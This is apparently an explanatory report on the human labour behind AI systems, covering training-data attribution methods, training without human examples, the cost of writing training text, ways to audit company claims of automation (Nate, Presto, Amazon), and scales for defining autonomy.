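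The estimates often differ from the measured effects of changing the data. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence scores corresponded only weakly to what happened when researchers removed examples or gave them more weight. *Under the Influence* (2026) found that high-scoring examples were relevant on average but didn't always have the property researchers were looking for. For instance, a search for the source of a model's rhymes might turn up prose on the same subject as the poem.

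Even an accurate score measures only the effect of a tiny change in the training data. Adding up the scores of half the documents wouldn't give the effect of removing that half, because each remaining document matters more as its substitutes disappear.

### Dividing the credit among documents

Data Shapley values account for these substitutes by applying the Shapley formula to pieces of training data. *Fast-DataShapley* (2025) describes the usual way to estimate these values. Researchers try only a random sample of the orders in which the pieces could be added, and cut an order short once adding more pieces makes almost no difference.

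The exact calculation requires training a separate model on every possible combination of pieces. The Pile, a widely used collection of training text, has 22 components, so it would require 2²², or about 4.2 million, models. If each document were treated as a separate piece, the calculation would be far beyond any computer.

*Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) describes a faster way to value documents, using a single training run. A model learns in many steps, each using a small batch of documents. At each step, the method estimates how much each document in the batch lowers the loss on some test text, by multiplying gradients much as influence functions do. A document's value is the sum of these amounts over the run. In tests on GPT-2, the simpler version of the method generally estimated the change at each step to within 10%, and a more elaborate version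 to within 4%. With enough memory, the simpler version adds almost no time to training.

About 16% of the valued text from the Pile had a negative value, and the model learned faster without it. General text contributed most early in training, while text close to the subject of the test mattered more later. Documents also received credit for test passages that covered the same topic in completely different words, so a search for copied sentences would underestimate what the model had learned from them.

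The values add up to the model's entire improvement during training. The data gets 100% of the credit because the method doesn't count the engineers or their computers as contributors. The method could help divide a royalty between writers, but it can't determine how large the royalty should be. It also uses the steps that training actually took, although the later steps would have been different if a document had been missing from the start.

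### Getting more from the same text

A developer who loses some human text can often make up for it with more computing power. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, cite estimates that each year the supply of web text grows by 3% and the computing power used for training quadruples. They trained models repeatedly on the same 200 million tokens, with stronger safeguards against memorising them, and averaged the predictions of several models. They estimated that, with unlimited computing power, the standard approach would need 5.17 times as much data to reach the same loss.

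The replacement is only partial, since a model that needs a fifth of the text still depends on that fifth. Repeating text also has limits. Lovelace and colleagues found that each additional pass through the same text does more damage than the last, especially to large models, and eventually further repetition makes the model worse. Developers can also have a model paraphrase the text, but *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) found that such derived text becomes less effective at larger scales.

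### Training without human examples

Some developers have removed a whole type of human input and trained the system another way, but people still supplied other inputs each time.

| Method | Human input removed | What people still supplied |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | Records of human games | The rules of Go, a reward for winning, the search method and the model's design |
| AI feedback (from 2022) | Some or all ratings of answers | Written instructions for rating, and the text from which the AI rater had learned |
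| DeepSeek-R1-Zero (2025) | Worked solutions for the reasoning stage | A starting model, problems with known answers, and programs to check the results |
| Absolute Zero (2025) | Practice tasks | A starting model, the types of task, and a programming language to run the answers |
| Self-play pretraining (2026) | All training text | A programming language, the reward, the model's design and its settings |

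The first version of AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, began by learning to predict moves from about 30 million positions in human games. It beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The following year, the company introduced AlphaGo Zero, which trained only on games against itself and after three days beat the 2016 version by 100 games to 0. This shows that a program could reach that level without human games, though not that those games had held the older program back, since the newer one also had a better design.

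Go is well suited to this method because its rules determine who won, but no such rule determines whether a summary is good. In 2022 Anthropic introduced a method in which a model compared answers for harmlessness using a short list of written principles, while people continued to rate helpfulness. Google researchers compared AI and human feedback in 2023. People preferred summaries from a model trained with AI feedback to those of an earlier model 71% of the time, compared with 73% for a model trained with human feedback. Replacing the human raters therefore made little difference to the result, but the AI rater had learned from human writing, so the method reduced new human work by relying on work people had already done.

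DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, learned to reason by trial and error. It attempted mathematics and programming problems many times, and a program rewarded it for correct answers in the required format. Its success rate on an American mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

The starting score of 15.6% is as important as the final 71.0%, because trial and error can only strengthen behaviour that sometimes succeeds. A model that solves one problem in six soon receives a reward, but one that succeeds once in a million attempts would need about a million attempts to get its first. DeepSeek's starting model got its initial ability from trillions of tokens of existing text. R1-Zero's output mixed languages and was hard to read, so the company added several thousand curated examples when it trained R1, the version meant for users.

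*Learning What to Practice* (2026) describes several more recent methods in which models also make up their own practice tasks. Absolute Zero writes programming tasks and runs code to check the solutions. R-Zero writes mathematics questions and rewards the question-writer when the solver is uncertain. Agent0 adds software tools and treats the most common answer among its own attempts as correct, which can reinforce a mistake that most attempts share. SPICE bases its questions and reference answers on documents, so it still draws on outside writing.

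Most such methods begin with a model that has already learned from human text. *Hallucination Self-Play* (2026) points out that these methods also work mainly in code and mathematics, where software can check the answers.

In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) removed the starting model too. They began with two models with random parameters. One writes short programs, and the other learns to predict their output. The first earns a reward for programs that let the second build on what it has recently learned. By round 512, the first model had written a program that produced the Fibonacci sequence (1, 1, 2, 3, 5 and so on). Writing programs at random would be expected to take more than 53,000 rounds to find one. The second model became steadily better at predicting web text, music and images without training on any of them.

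People still guided the process. The researchers tried several rewards before choosing one, and used real web text and DNA to select the training settings. Practice material generated from human-designed grammars also gave better results on text and code. The models were tiny, with fewer than 25 million parameters.

Cowsik and colleagues distinguish patterns that occur in many kinds of data, such as repetition and nesting, from facts about a particular world. A computer can generate the patterns, but a model can't learn the capital of France by practicing on random programs. Facts have to come from the world, though not always through human writing, since a thermometer can record the temperature. Learning the patterns first can still reduce the need for real data. A model that began with self-play needed 320 million tokens of real audio to finish learning, compared with 496 million for one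 that started from scratch.

### What it would cost to write the data again

Another approach is to price the labour. Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, estimated what it would cost to pay people to write the training data of 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024. They assumed that people write 30 words a minute and earn $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. At 1,800 words an hour, a thousand words would cost $2.14 and a trillion would cost $2.1 billion.

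At these rates, they estimate that the text would cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the models. The ratio was about 300 for GPT-4 and 6,000 for DeepSeek-V3, which is well above that range.

The estimate is deliberately low, since writing 30 words a minute leaves almost no time to think. The same method would put the cost of writing the 40 million words of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at $85,560, but its publisher spent $32 million on the 15th edition, not counting printing.

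But replacement cost can also exaggerate what the text is worth to developers, who would buy less if they had to pay for it. In the scaling-law example, the second 3 billion tokens might contain 2.25 billion words, which would cost $4.8 million and lower a very small model's loss by 0.11. People also wrote most web text for other readers, so the cost of writing it wasn't only for AI.

A share of cost also doesn't show who does the work today. If writing GPT-4's training text cost 300 times as much as training the model, people account for 99.7% of the combined cost, but this is a one-off expense. Writing 10 trillion words at 30 words a minute takes 5.6 billion hours. If a model trained on them gives a trillion answers, that is 20 seconds of past human work per answer. Over ten trillion answers, the same writing comes to 2 seconds each.

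Developers do pay for some new data, especially from experts. Mercor recruits professionals such as doctors and lawyers to write and grade training tasks. In October 2025 it said it was paying them more than $1.5 million a day, at an average of more than $85 an hour, which would buy roughly 17,600 hours of work a day. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion over the following year on training environments, which are simulated workplaces where agents practise tasks and receive a score. Both figures are more than a year old.

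Other data workers earn far less. *Challenging the Myth of AI Autonomy* cites International Labour Organization surveys from 2022–23, in which workers in Kenya earned $1.10 an hour and those at outsourcing companies in India earned $2.20. One hour from an expert paid $85 an hour costs as much as 77 hours from a Kenyan worker. If a company spends more on human data, it may be using more hours of human work or just hiring more expensive workers.

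### If the human supply stopped today

People disagree about whether this past work makes a current system less autonomous. *Challenging the Myth of AI Autonomy* calls autonomous intelligence a "convenient fiction", because AI systems depend on people to clean data, write sample answers, rank outputs and assist vehicles remotely. Guest similarly warns that chatbot users can forget the low-paid workers who may have refined the system recently, or may be refining it while the users type.

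The opposing view compares training to a person's education. Kandpal and Raffel, who disagree with it, give the example of a software engineer who reads a blog post about a programming language, makes their company's product much faster and gets a promotion. Nobody would say the blogger did part of the engineer's job.

Kandpal and Raffel discuss this comparison as an argument about payment, which is a separate question from whether a system is autonomous. An engineer who learned from a stolen textbook might owe the publisher money but would be just as able to work alone.

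One way to test both views is to ask what would happen if the people involved stopped working today. If everyone who approves replies at the scheduling firm Julie Desk stopped, no more emails would go out. If Waymo's remote agents stopped, some cars would soon get stuck. But if everyone who labels data or writes web pages stopped, a language model sorting a batch of old letters would still finish the job. *Challenging the Myth of AI Autonomy* lists remote assistance and data labelling together, although only remote assistance is part of the system's work at runtime.

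The education comparison is therefore accurate for tonight's letters but less convincing over several years. A doctor continues to learn from patients after leaving medical school, but a model's parameters usually stay fixed until its developer trains it again. The model may be able to look up new information, but somebody has to write or record that information first.

The critics' point is stronger for the next version of the model. Without new human work, developers could still train on old text again, use AI feedback and have models practise on tasks that software can check. Progress in mathematics and programming might continue for some time. A model that writes condolence letters would be harder to improve, because developers would have no new human judgements to check whether its AI rater was still rewarding good letters.

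A company can measure part of this dependence by keeping an old version of its model and testing it on current work, without letting it look anything up. Suppose a support chatbot answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly today, and changes to products and prices make 2% of its remaining correct answers out of date each month. After a year without updates, it would answer about 628 correctly. A chess program also left without updates for a year would play as well as before, because the rules of chess would be the same.

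## Checking a company's claim that its system is automatic

An investor may see some of a company's internal records and a regulator can demand them, but a customer or journalist may have only the product and the company's statements about it. All four can learn a lot about how much of the work people do, because workers take time to do a task, have to be paid, keep regular hours and are sometimes absent.

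It makes sense to start with the cheapest checks:

1. Restate the claim so that a number could prove it wrong.
2. Ask for the task log and the staffing records, including those for contractors.
3. Calculate the most work those people could have done.
4. Compare response times at different hours, and for easy and difficult tasks.
5. Find out what happened when workers were absent.
6. Check how labour costs change as the number of tasks grows.
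7. Pick completed tasks at random and trace who did each one.

### Pinning down the claim

When an investment firm was considering backing the shopping app Nate, an employee of the firm asked Nate's founder how often "a human needs to get involved". He replied on February 28, 2020 that the success rate was 93% to 97%, and above 99% for Nate's target customers and the most popular sites, according to a civil complaint by the SEC (2025), the US securities regulator.

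The investor asked a good question, but the answer was too qualified to show how much of the work was automated. It covered "the automation piece only", excluded failures such as declined credit cards, assumed a user base that represented the entire world, and gave no number of orders. The investor could then have asked, "Of the orders customers placed last month, how many went through without an employee or contractor entering anything?" If the SEC's allegations are true, an accurate answer would have been "almost none".

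"Our AI does this automatically" contains three claims: that the work is automatic, that AI does it, and that the AI belongs to the company. The SEC alleges that in autumn 2021 Nate began to complete a significant portion of orders without manual work, but that it used bots, simpler programs that worked only on websites they had been trained on. The difference matters to an investor even if no person works on an order, because someone has to prepare a bot for each new shop and repair it when the shop changes its pages.

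### Asking for records

A useful log records when each task arrived and finished, which accounts worked on it, which accounts belonged to people, and what each one changed. The staffing records should include invoices from outsourcing firms, since hidden workers are often not the company's own employees.

The answer also depends on whom one asks. According to the SEC, Nate's founder told the automation engineers not to discuss the state of the AI with other staff, so most employees couldn't see how little of it worked. A salesperson might have repeated the company's claims in good faith. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, which brought the criminal case, alleges that the founder justified this secrecy by calling the automation figures a "trade secret". An investor who is told this can refuse to invest until the company shares the figures.

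### The staffing test

Suppose a service has 50 workers who each work 420 minutes a day, and a task takes a person 2 minutes. Together they work 21,000 minutes a day, enough for 10,500 tasks. They could be doing all the tasks if the service handles 10,000 a day, but at most about 1% of them if it handles a million.

As at the support desk, the limit is much higher if people only check the software's work. At 5 seconds per approval, the same 50 workers could approve 252,000 tasks a day, about a quarter of the million.

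Hourly figures make the test stricter. If the smaller service runs day and night in three shifts, about 17 people are on duty at once and can do at most 510 tasks an hour. If it completes 1,500 tasks in its busiest hour without a backlog, people did at most about a third of them, even though the daily total is low enough that people could have done every task.

Even then, the result is only a maximum, because the 50 workers might spend their days labelling training data or answering the telephone.

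### Response times, absences and costs

Software usually slows down when many customers use it at once or when a task requires more computing. A service that relies on people also slows down at shift changes, at lunch and on public holidays. Noon in Manila is midnight in New York for much of the year, so if an American shopping app is slowest when its customers are asleep and workers in Manila are at lunch, people are probably doing some of the work.

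Comparing easy and hard orders also helps. If easy orders take 8 seconds at any hour, while those with unusual sizes or addresses take 6 minutes by day and 15 at a shift change, the share of slow orders gives a rough estimate of how many go to people. The timing needs to run until the shop itself confirms the purchase, because an app can confirm an order instantly and leave someone to type it in later. The SEC alleges that Nate's founder claimed an average of 10 seconds per order, when the contractors who entered the orders would have needed much longer.

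Response times can't always show whether a person or a machine produced an answer. A company could delay all its answers to hide the difference, and some AI systems take minutes to work through a hard problem.

An unplanned absence of workers can serve as a removal test, showing whether a system depends on them. According to the Nate indictment, quoted in PhilSTAR Life's *Tech CEO charged with fraud* (2025), a natural disaster in the Philippines in October 2021 created a backlog of customers' purchases, and the founder then had an employee set up a second call centre in Romania. A disaster in the Philippines shouldn't stop software from making purchases in America, unless the software or its servers were also in the Philippines.

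Estimating the human share from a backlog requires completion figures. If a service normally finishes 1,000 orders an hour but only 150 while its workers are away, about 85% of orders needed a person, provided demand and the servers stayed the same. A company can run this test deliberately by calling its reviewers into an hour-long meeting, unless their job is to prevent accidents.

An auditor who has cost figures can compare the company's spending on labour at two levels of demand. Suppose orders double from 10,000 to 20,000 a day and the daily bill for contractors rises from $5,000 to $9,500. Each extra order then costs 45 cents in labour. At $6 an hour, that pays for 4.5 minutes of work, so if entering an order by hand takes 5 minutes, people could be entering 90% of the new orders. If the bill had risen by only $200, it would have paid for 12 seconds of work per extra order. Some of the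 money may go to labelling training data, so the auditor should ask for invoices that list labelling separately from order entry.

### Sampling tasks at random

An investor's own test purchases are a poor sample of how a system normally works. The SEC alleges that Nate's founder kept engineers on standby during product demonstrations to make sure test purchases went through. He also allegedly gave engineers a "VIP" list of potential investors' email addresses so that workers could promptly complete any orders those investors placed later. One employee of an investment firm made a successful purchase and then believed that the app worked as described.

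It is better for the auditor to choose tasks from the full list of those completed, after the month has ended, using random numbers that the company can't predict. If a person worked on 45 of 300 sampled tasks, the estimated share is 15%, with a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. If the auditor finds no human work in the sample, the true share could still be as high as 1%. An outsider without the list can approximate this sample by having people with no visible connection to the investigation use the service at different times.

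### Where the Nate case stands

The claims about Nate are still allegations. MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025) reports that the founder, Albert Saniger, pleaded not guilty in December 2025 and was released on a $250,000 bond. The law firm Quinn Emanuel wrote in June 2026 that the criminal and civil cases were both at an early stage, and that the criminal case had a status conference scheduled for November 5. According to the firm's *The First Real Test* (2026), the Nate case is the first over statements about AI to head for trial instead of a settlement.

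The three accounts of how much work people did differ, but all could be right if people did nearly everything until the company began using bots in autumn 2021. Prosecutors put the automation rate at effectively zero. Combs (2025), in *Founder who used Filipino workers instead of AI to run app charged*, quotes court documents saying that contractors completed orders "at times" and bots did so at others. Engadget's *Tech founder charged with fraud* cites a 2022 report by The Information, a technology news site, whose sources said that people handled between 60% and 100% of transactions during 2021.

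After The Information's article appeared, Saniger allegedly gave a very different account, saying that Nate used people only for payment risk, labelling and training, and completing purchases in certain "edge cases". A random sample of orders from that month could have shown which account was more accurate.

### Presto and the 95% that left out the workers

Presto Automation sold Presto Voice, a system that took orders at drive-through restaurants. The company told investors that the system eliminated human order taking and achieved "non-intervention" rates above 95%. The SEC found (*In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc*, 2025) that this rate counted only interventions by restaurant staff and left out the workers Presto had hired in places such as the Philippines and India to enter the orders.

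Until September 2022, all the Presto Voice units in restaurants ran on another company's AI, which Presto had described as its own. Restaurants began using the first version of Presto's own technology that month. For every order, software turned the customer's speech into text, a remote worker read the text and entered the order, and software read the confirmation aloud. From June 2023 Presto tried out a more advanced version in a few restaurants, where people still entered about 70% of orders.

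Presto's managers knew the measure could mislead. One warned in January 2023 that the company was telling investors about 95% accuracy when the AI was doing "NONE of the work".

These are official findings, but Presto settled without admitting or denying them. Ropes & Gray's *AI Washing Enforcement in the Final Days of the Gensler Administration* (2025) notes that the SEC imposed no civil penalty, citing Presto's finances and cooperation. By then Presto's shares had been delisted from Nasdaq.

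The non-intervention rate would also have made a real improvement look like a decline. Restaurant Dive reports that Presto tested a version with no remote workers, in which restaurant staff take over when the AI can't complete an order. Suppose remote workers used to enter every order, and restaurant staff stepped in on 5 out of 100. In the new version, the AI completes 85 out of 100 and restaurant staff take the other 15. The share of orders with human help drops from 100% to 15%, but the non-intervention rate falls from 95% to 85%.

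### What Amazon's reviewers did

In shops with Amazon's Just Walk Out technology, customers take what they want and leave, and the system uses cameras and sensors to work out what to charge them. The Information reported in May 2023 that, as of mid-2022, more than 1,000 people in India worked on it, labelling images and video to train the model and double-checking some transactions. *Amazon Rethinks Cashier-Free Stores* reports that the system needed about 700 human reviews for every 1,000 sales, compared with Amazon's target of 20 to 50. Scientific American notes that the figure of 700 came from an anonymous source.

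Few people noticed the report until April 2024, when Amazon said it was removing the technology from its American grocery shops. A version of the report then spread in which workers in India watched shoppers live and wrote their receipts. Amazon (2024) denied this, saying that its staff label shopping data and that software generates the receipts.

Dilip Kumar, an Amazon vice-president, gave a fuller answer in *Amazon's co-inventor of 'Just Walk Out' tech* (Del Rey, 2024). He said staff labelled video for training, checked a small sample for accuracy, and verified purchases when the software's confidence was too low. He acknowledged that Amazon had labelled a "significant portion" of early visits to its large shops, but said this did not happen while the system was producing receipts. He thought the figure of 700 in 1,000 sounded high, but declined to give the share of receipts that people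 review.

Amazon therefore admits that people review some receipts, but disputes how many. Its denial about live video doesn't rule out human help at runtime, because someone could check a recording before the receipt goes out. The total of 700 reviews doesn't show how many happened at runtime. If 650 of them were training labels added a week later, people helped with at most 5% of sales at runtime, but if those 650 were checks made before the receipt went out, the share could be 65%.

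The staffing test can't settle this. A thousand people working 420 minutes a day, 250 days a year, would work 105 million minutes a year. Amazon said in April 2024 that Just Walk Out shops had sold over 18 million items, so one year's work would allow almost 6 minutes for every item ever sold. Amazon told Scientific American that "far fewer" people did this work than reported, but even a tenth as many would have had 35 seconds per item. An auditor would need to know when each review took place and when the matching receipt was issued.

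### Demonstrations that mislead without a false statement

Some demonstrations hide human work without anyone saying anything untrue. Just Tech describes a researcher's year in a robotics laboratory. At a competition, the researcher watched a humanoid robot complete an obstacle course while two engineers supported a frame that would catch it if it fell and two more steered it by keyboard and remote control. The project leader told the crowd that this was the team's latest robot, in use for the first time, which may well have been true. The camera operator stood close to the team, but only the robot was in the picture.

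Editing can have the same effect. Another humanoid failed for months to take the cap off a bottle, then succeeded one night, and that success became one second of a promotional video. If a robot succeeds in 2% of attempts, a team that films 50 attempts has a 64% chance of recording at least one success. A customer who saw only that genuine clip would be wrong to expect the robot to open the next bottle.

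The engineers may not have been trying to deceive anyone, since they had come to see repairs and failed attempts as ordinary "tinkering" not worth mentioning to outsiders. If asked whether the robot did the task by itself, they may honestly say yes and leave out the people who prepared the room. Better questions are how many attempts the team made, who was off camera, whether anyone could send the robot commands, and what people had changed in the room beforehand.

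Careful wording doesn't always protect a company. The lorry maker Nikola released a video of a prototype that seemed to be driving along a road but was rolling downhill. Quinn Emanuel reports that the video was part of an SEC case over misleading statements, which Nikola settled for $125 million without admitting or denying the findings.

### When the hidden workers are the myth

Builder.ai, a London company that became insolvent in May 2025, sold app development with help from an AI assistant called Natasha. The company had built software that generated code using existing language models, and it also paid human developers to build customers' apps. After the insolvency, a story spread online that Natasha was 700 engineers in India pretending to be a machine. The Pragmatic Engineer, a software newsletter, spoke to former employees and reported that the story was false.

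The story was believable partly because the Wall Street Journal had reported in 2019 that the company, then called Engineer.ai, exaggerated how much its AI did. But developers who build an app over several weeks do a different job from workers who impersonate a chatbot. The staffing test wouldn't have exposed the mistake, since 700 people could write 147,000 two-minute replies a day. Timing the tool would have been more informative, because nobody can type a hundred lines of code in ten seconds. The company's worst problem seems to have been its accounts. Bloomberg reported sales of about $55 million for 2024, a quarter of the $220 million the company had projected.

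Waymo's remote agents in the Philippines advise its robotaxis instead of driving them, and there are only enough of these agents to control about 1% of its cars at once. The claim that they drive the cars grew out of a Waymo executive's statement to the US Senate in early 2026 that some of the company's remote staff worked in the Philippines. Just Tech cites a headline from that week saying that Waymo's autopilot was "often just guys from the Philippines". The Office of Senator Markey (2026) wrote that remote assistants do not directly steer or brake, but its letter reasonably added that a very specific instruction to the software can be hard to distinguish from driving.

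Figures also change as they are repeated. The Information's *What's Behind Headlines About Amazon's 'Just Walk Out' Feature* (2024) describes how online media distorted its Amazon story. A year later, Combs wrote that "thousands" of contract workers in India routinely had to step in, although the original report had given a figure of more than 1,000, which included people who labelled training data. PhilSTAR Life reported that workers completed over 70% of Presto's orders, but that figure applied only to the few restaurants with the newest version, so the report made Presto look more automated than it was.

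### Disclosures that would let outsiders check

A company could make most of this detective work unnecessary by publishing, for each product and period:

- what counts as a task, and whether contractors and customers' staff count as people;
- the number of tasks, how many a person worked on before the result took effect, and how many of those the person changed;
- the number that people labelled or checked only afterwards;
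- how many people were on duty at each hour, including contractors, and in which roles;
- response times with and without human help;
- an outside auditor's results from a random sample.

The first two items are enough to calculate the share of tasks touched by a person. The autonomy coefficient also requires knowing which tasks would have stopped without a person. In his letters to robotaxi companies, Markey asked for several of these figures, their procedures for logging and auditing remote help, and details of every crash that remote help had contributed to.

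Some companies will object, as Tesla did to Markey, that such figures are trade secrets. Nate's founder allegedly gave the same reason for hiding an automation rate of zero. A company with a sincere concern could let an auditor bound by confidentiality examine the exact figures and publish only a range, such as "people worked on between 1% and 5% of orders". This would give customers the information they need while revealing much less to rivals.

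May Mobility's objection that companies' figures aren't comparable is fair, and Markey's office gives a good example in a footnote. A former Waymo remote operator said in 2021 that he had to intervene around 30 times a day, while Waymo had reported 21 disengagements in over 600,000 miles for all of 2020. The office found the discrepancy unexplained. The official figure covered only testing in California, and the operator may have been helping cars elsewhere or counting events that the state's definition left out. Publishing the definition next to the count would let readers see which explanation was right, and they could at least compare each company's figures with its own earlier ones.

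Presto eventually published figures of this kind, after learning that the SEC was investigating. In December 2023 it told investors, in a few sentences, that remote workers were involved in every order at most of its restaurants and in about 70% of orders at those testing the newest version. It also said that, on average, 85% of orders needed no help from restaurant staff.

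## Deciding whether to call a system autonomous or a hybrid

Presto's drive-through system worked largely without help from restaurant staff, but at most restaurants it depended completely on remote workers. A claim of autonomy is therefore incomplete without details of which people the system doesn't need, for which task and under which conditions.

In a simpler example, Guest compares the alarm clock with Mary Smith, who woke London dockers with a peashooter in 1931. The clock can replace Smith at making a noise at a set time, as long as someone sets it and it has power. It can't fully replace her at getting a docker out of bed, because people sleep through alarms and Smith could keep shooting until he got up.

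Researchers have proposed several criteria for autonomy. These criteria often give different results for the same system because they concern different people, such as its driver, its user or whoever chose its goal.

### Who takes over when the software fails

The best-known scale is for road vehicles. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from an engineering association, sorts driving features by what they leave to a person:

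- **Level 0:** a person does all the driving, though the car may give warnings or brake in an emergency.
- **Level 1:** software either steers or controls the speed, and the driver does the rest.
- **Level 2:** software does both, while the driver watches the road and corrects mistakes.
- **Level 3:** software does all the driving, but a person must be ready to take over when it asks.
- **Level 4:** software does all the driving and, if it can't continue, reaches a safe stop by itself. It works only within set limits, such as one city or fair weather.
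- **Level 5:** the same, but anywhere a typically skilled person could drive.

Remote advice doesn't lower the level, because the software is still driving. In one of SAE International's examples, a Level 4 car stops for an object that looks too large to drive over. A remote assistant looks through the car's cameras, sees an empty bag and tells the car to proceed. But a feature that relies on a remote person to take over the driving when it fails is Level 3, even if this happens only occasionally.

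A Level 4 feature has to be able to stop safely without help, but it may need help to finish the trip. A taxi that pulled over ten times on every journey to wait for advice could still be Level 4. The scale describes who is responsible for safety, so it can't replace an intervention rate.

The manufacturer assigns a driving feature's level according to what the feature is meant to do. Nobody measures the level on the road, and SAE International considers it impossible to write a complete set of tests that would verify it. A person who falls asleep while a Level 3 feature is driving is still supposed to take over. Similarly, a feature designed for Level 4 keeps that level while a test driver supervises it and intervenes.

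SAE International advises against using the term "autonomous". It also recommends describing the driving, rather than the vehicle, as automated, since one car can have a Level 2 feature for motorways and a Level 4 feature for parking.

### Who decides and who acts

An older scale applies to any machine that shares decisions with a person. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) developed it in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a report on remotely operated underwater vehicles. In the version now in common use, a person does everything at level 1. The computer lists the options at level 2, narrows them down at level 3 and recommends one at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its recommendation if the person approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the person vetoes it in time. At levels 7 to 9 it acts first and informs the person afterward, always at level 7, only on request at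 level 8, and only when its program determines that it should at level 9. At level 10 it decides and acts without regard to the person.

A single number for a whole task may not show which parts people do and which parts the system does. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*, therefore rate four functions separately: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A hospital system might take a scan and mark a suspicious spot automatically, but leave the diagnosis and the operation to a surgeon. It would score high on the first two functions and low on the others.

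This helps describe what happened when a Waymo car passed a stopped school bus in Austin. The car gathered the information, and a remote agent did part of the analysis, wrongly answering that the bus's signals were not active. The car then decided to drive on and did so. Someone who asks only who made the final decision would name the software, although the agent's answer probably determined that decision.

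### What the user still has to do

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. Their scale has five levels, each named after the role left to the user:

1. An **operator** plans the work and calls on the agent for help.
2. A **collaborator** shares the planning and the work with the agent, and can take over its part at any time.
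3. A **consultant** gives feedback and preferences while the agent leads.
4. An **approver** responds only when the agent is stuck, needs a password or wants permission for something consequential.
5. An **observer** can watch, or switch the agent off in an emergency, but can't otherwise influence it.

They treat the level of autonomy as a design choice, separate from ability. A developer could build an agent at any of the five levels from one capable model. They also separate autonomy from agency, meaning the capacity to form an intention and act on it. An agent that can use only a calculator has little agency, but it is highly autonomous if it processes figures all day unsupervised. An agent with dozens of tools that keeps asking its user for advice has more agency and less autonomy.

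The scale has two limitations for estimating the human share. A user can be another AI system, so an agent that needs a second agent's approval for every action is at level 4 even if no person is involved. The scale also covers only users, so it leaves out workers the company hires to help behind the scenes.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang propose to test an agent's level by first running it alone and then adding more help in each round until it reaches a pass mark. The level therefore depends on the pass mark. Suppose an agent completes 70% of tasks alone, 85% with approvals and 95% with advice as well. It is at level 5 if the pass mark is 65%, level 4 if it is 80%, and level 3 if it is 90%. The test also makes the level depend on the agent's ability. An agent built to accept no input from its user is at level 5 by definition, but if it failed too many tasks, the testers would go on to check whether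 it passed at a lower level.

AI companies define agents by different criteria. OpenAI defines them as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf" (quoted in Lassiter and Bent), while Anthropic defines them as systems in which language models direct their own processes and use of tools. A coding agent that plans every step but stops for permission fits Anthropic's definition better than OpenAI's. The confusion can also affect users. In research cited by Lassiter and Bent, some participants misunderstood when they needed to take over from an agent, and hesitated to give it instructions because they didn't know how much it would do.

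### Who chooses the goal

The scales described so far don't cover who chooses the task. For example, SAE International's definition of the driving task explicitly excludes decisions about whether, when and where to travel.

Choosing the question can be the hardest part of scientific research. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) distinguishes four kinds of system. An assistant helps with particular activities under close human direction. An agentic system carries out a computer-based research project in many steps. A self-driving laboratory chooses, runs and analyses physical experiments within a set field. An AI Scientist also forms hypotheses and revises them based on the results.

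By this standard, a system can be very useful without being scientifically autonomous. AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, has predicted more than 200 million structures. But people generally choose the problem, the training data and the measure of success for a predictive model, and King doesn't count prediction alone as scientific autonomy.

King's leading example of an AI Scientist is Adam, a robot that King and colleagues built to study yeast genes. Adam formed hypotheses, chose experiments to decide between them, ran the experiments and interpreted the results, but people had chosen its subject. King's definition of an AI Scientist sensibly requires "a specified degree of autonomy", so anyone who uses the term has to say how much the system did.

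*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) rates agents on four separate scales: autonomy, efficacy (how much they can change their surroundings), goal complexity and generality (how many kinds of task they can handle). A thermostat can run for years without anyone touching it, so it rates high on autonomy but very low on goal complexity. Goal complexity does not measure who chose the goal, since a person can give an agent a very complicated assignment.

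If a system had to choose its own goals to count as autonomous, the word would be almost useless for commercial products, which customers buy to pursue goals of their own. Most employees wouldn't meet that requirement either. It makes more sense to report separately who chose the goal, particularly when a company claims to have automated research.

### When the law treats a decision as solely automated

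For some decisions about people, the label has legal consequences. Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. A typical example is the automatic refusal of an online loan application. There are exceptions if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented to it.

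A company might try to avoid the GDPR's restrictions on solely automated decisions by having an employee click "confirm". Under guidelines that European data protection authorities endorsed in 2018, a token gesture like this does not count as human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

Suppose a bank's software recommends refusing loans, and a clerk with no power to overrule it must confirm each refusal before it takes effect. The autonomy coefficient α is 0, because α depends on whether the process has to wait for a person. The law would still treat the refusals as solely automated, because the clerk has no real influence over them.

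Courts have had to apply this distinction. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered the cases of drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated over alleged fraud. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the decisions, but the court found that in several cases the staff's involvement was little more than symbolic.

Later that year, the EU's Court of Justice considered the system boundary in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA calculated a score for each person, and banks used the scores when deciding on loans. The court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank draws strongly on it, even though the bank decides whether to grant the loan. Having a person make the final decision therefore doesn't necessarily make the whole process human.

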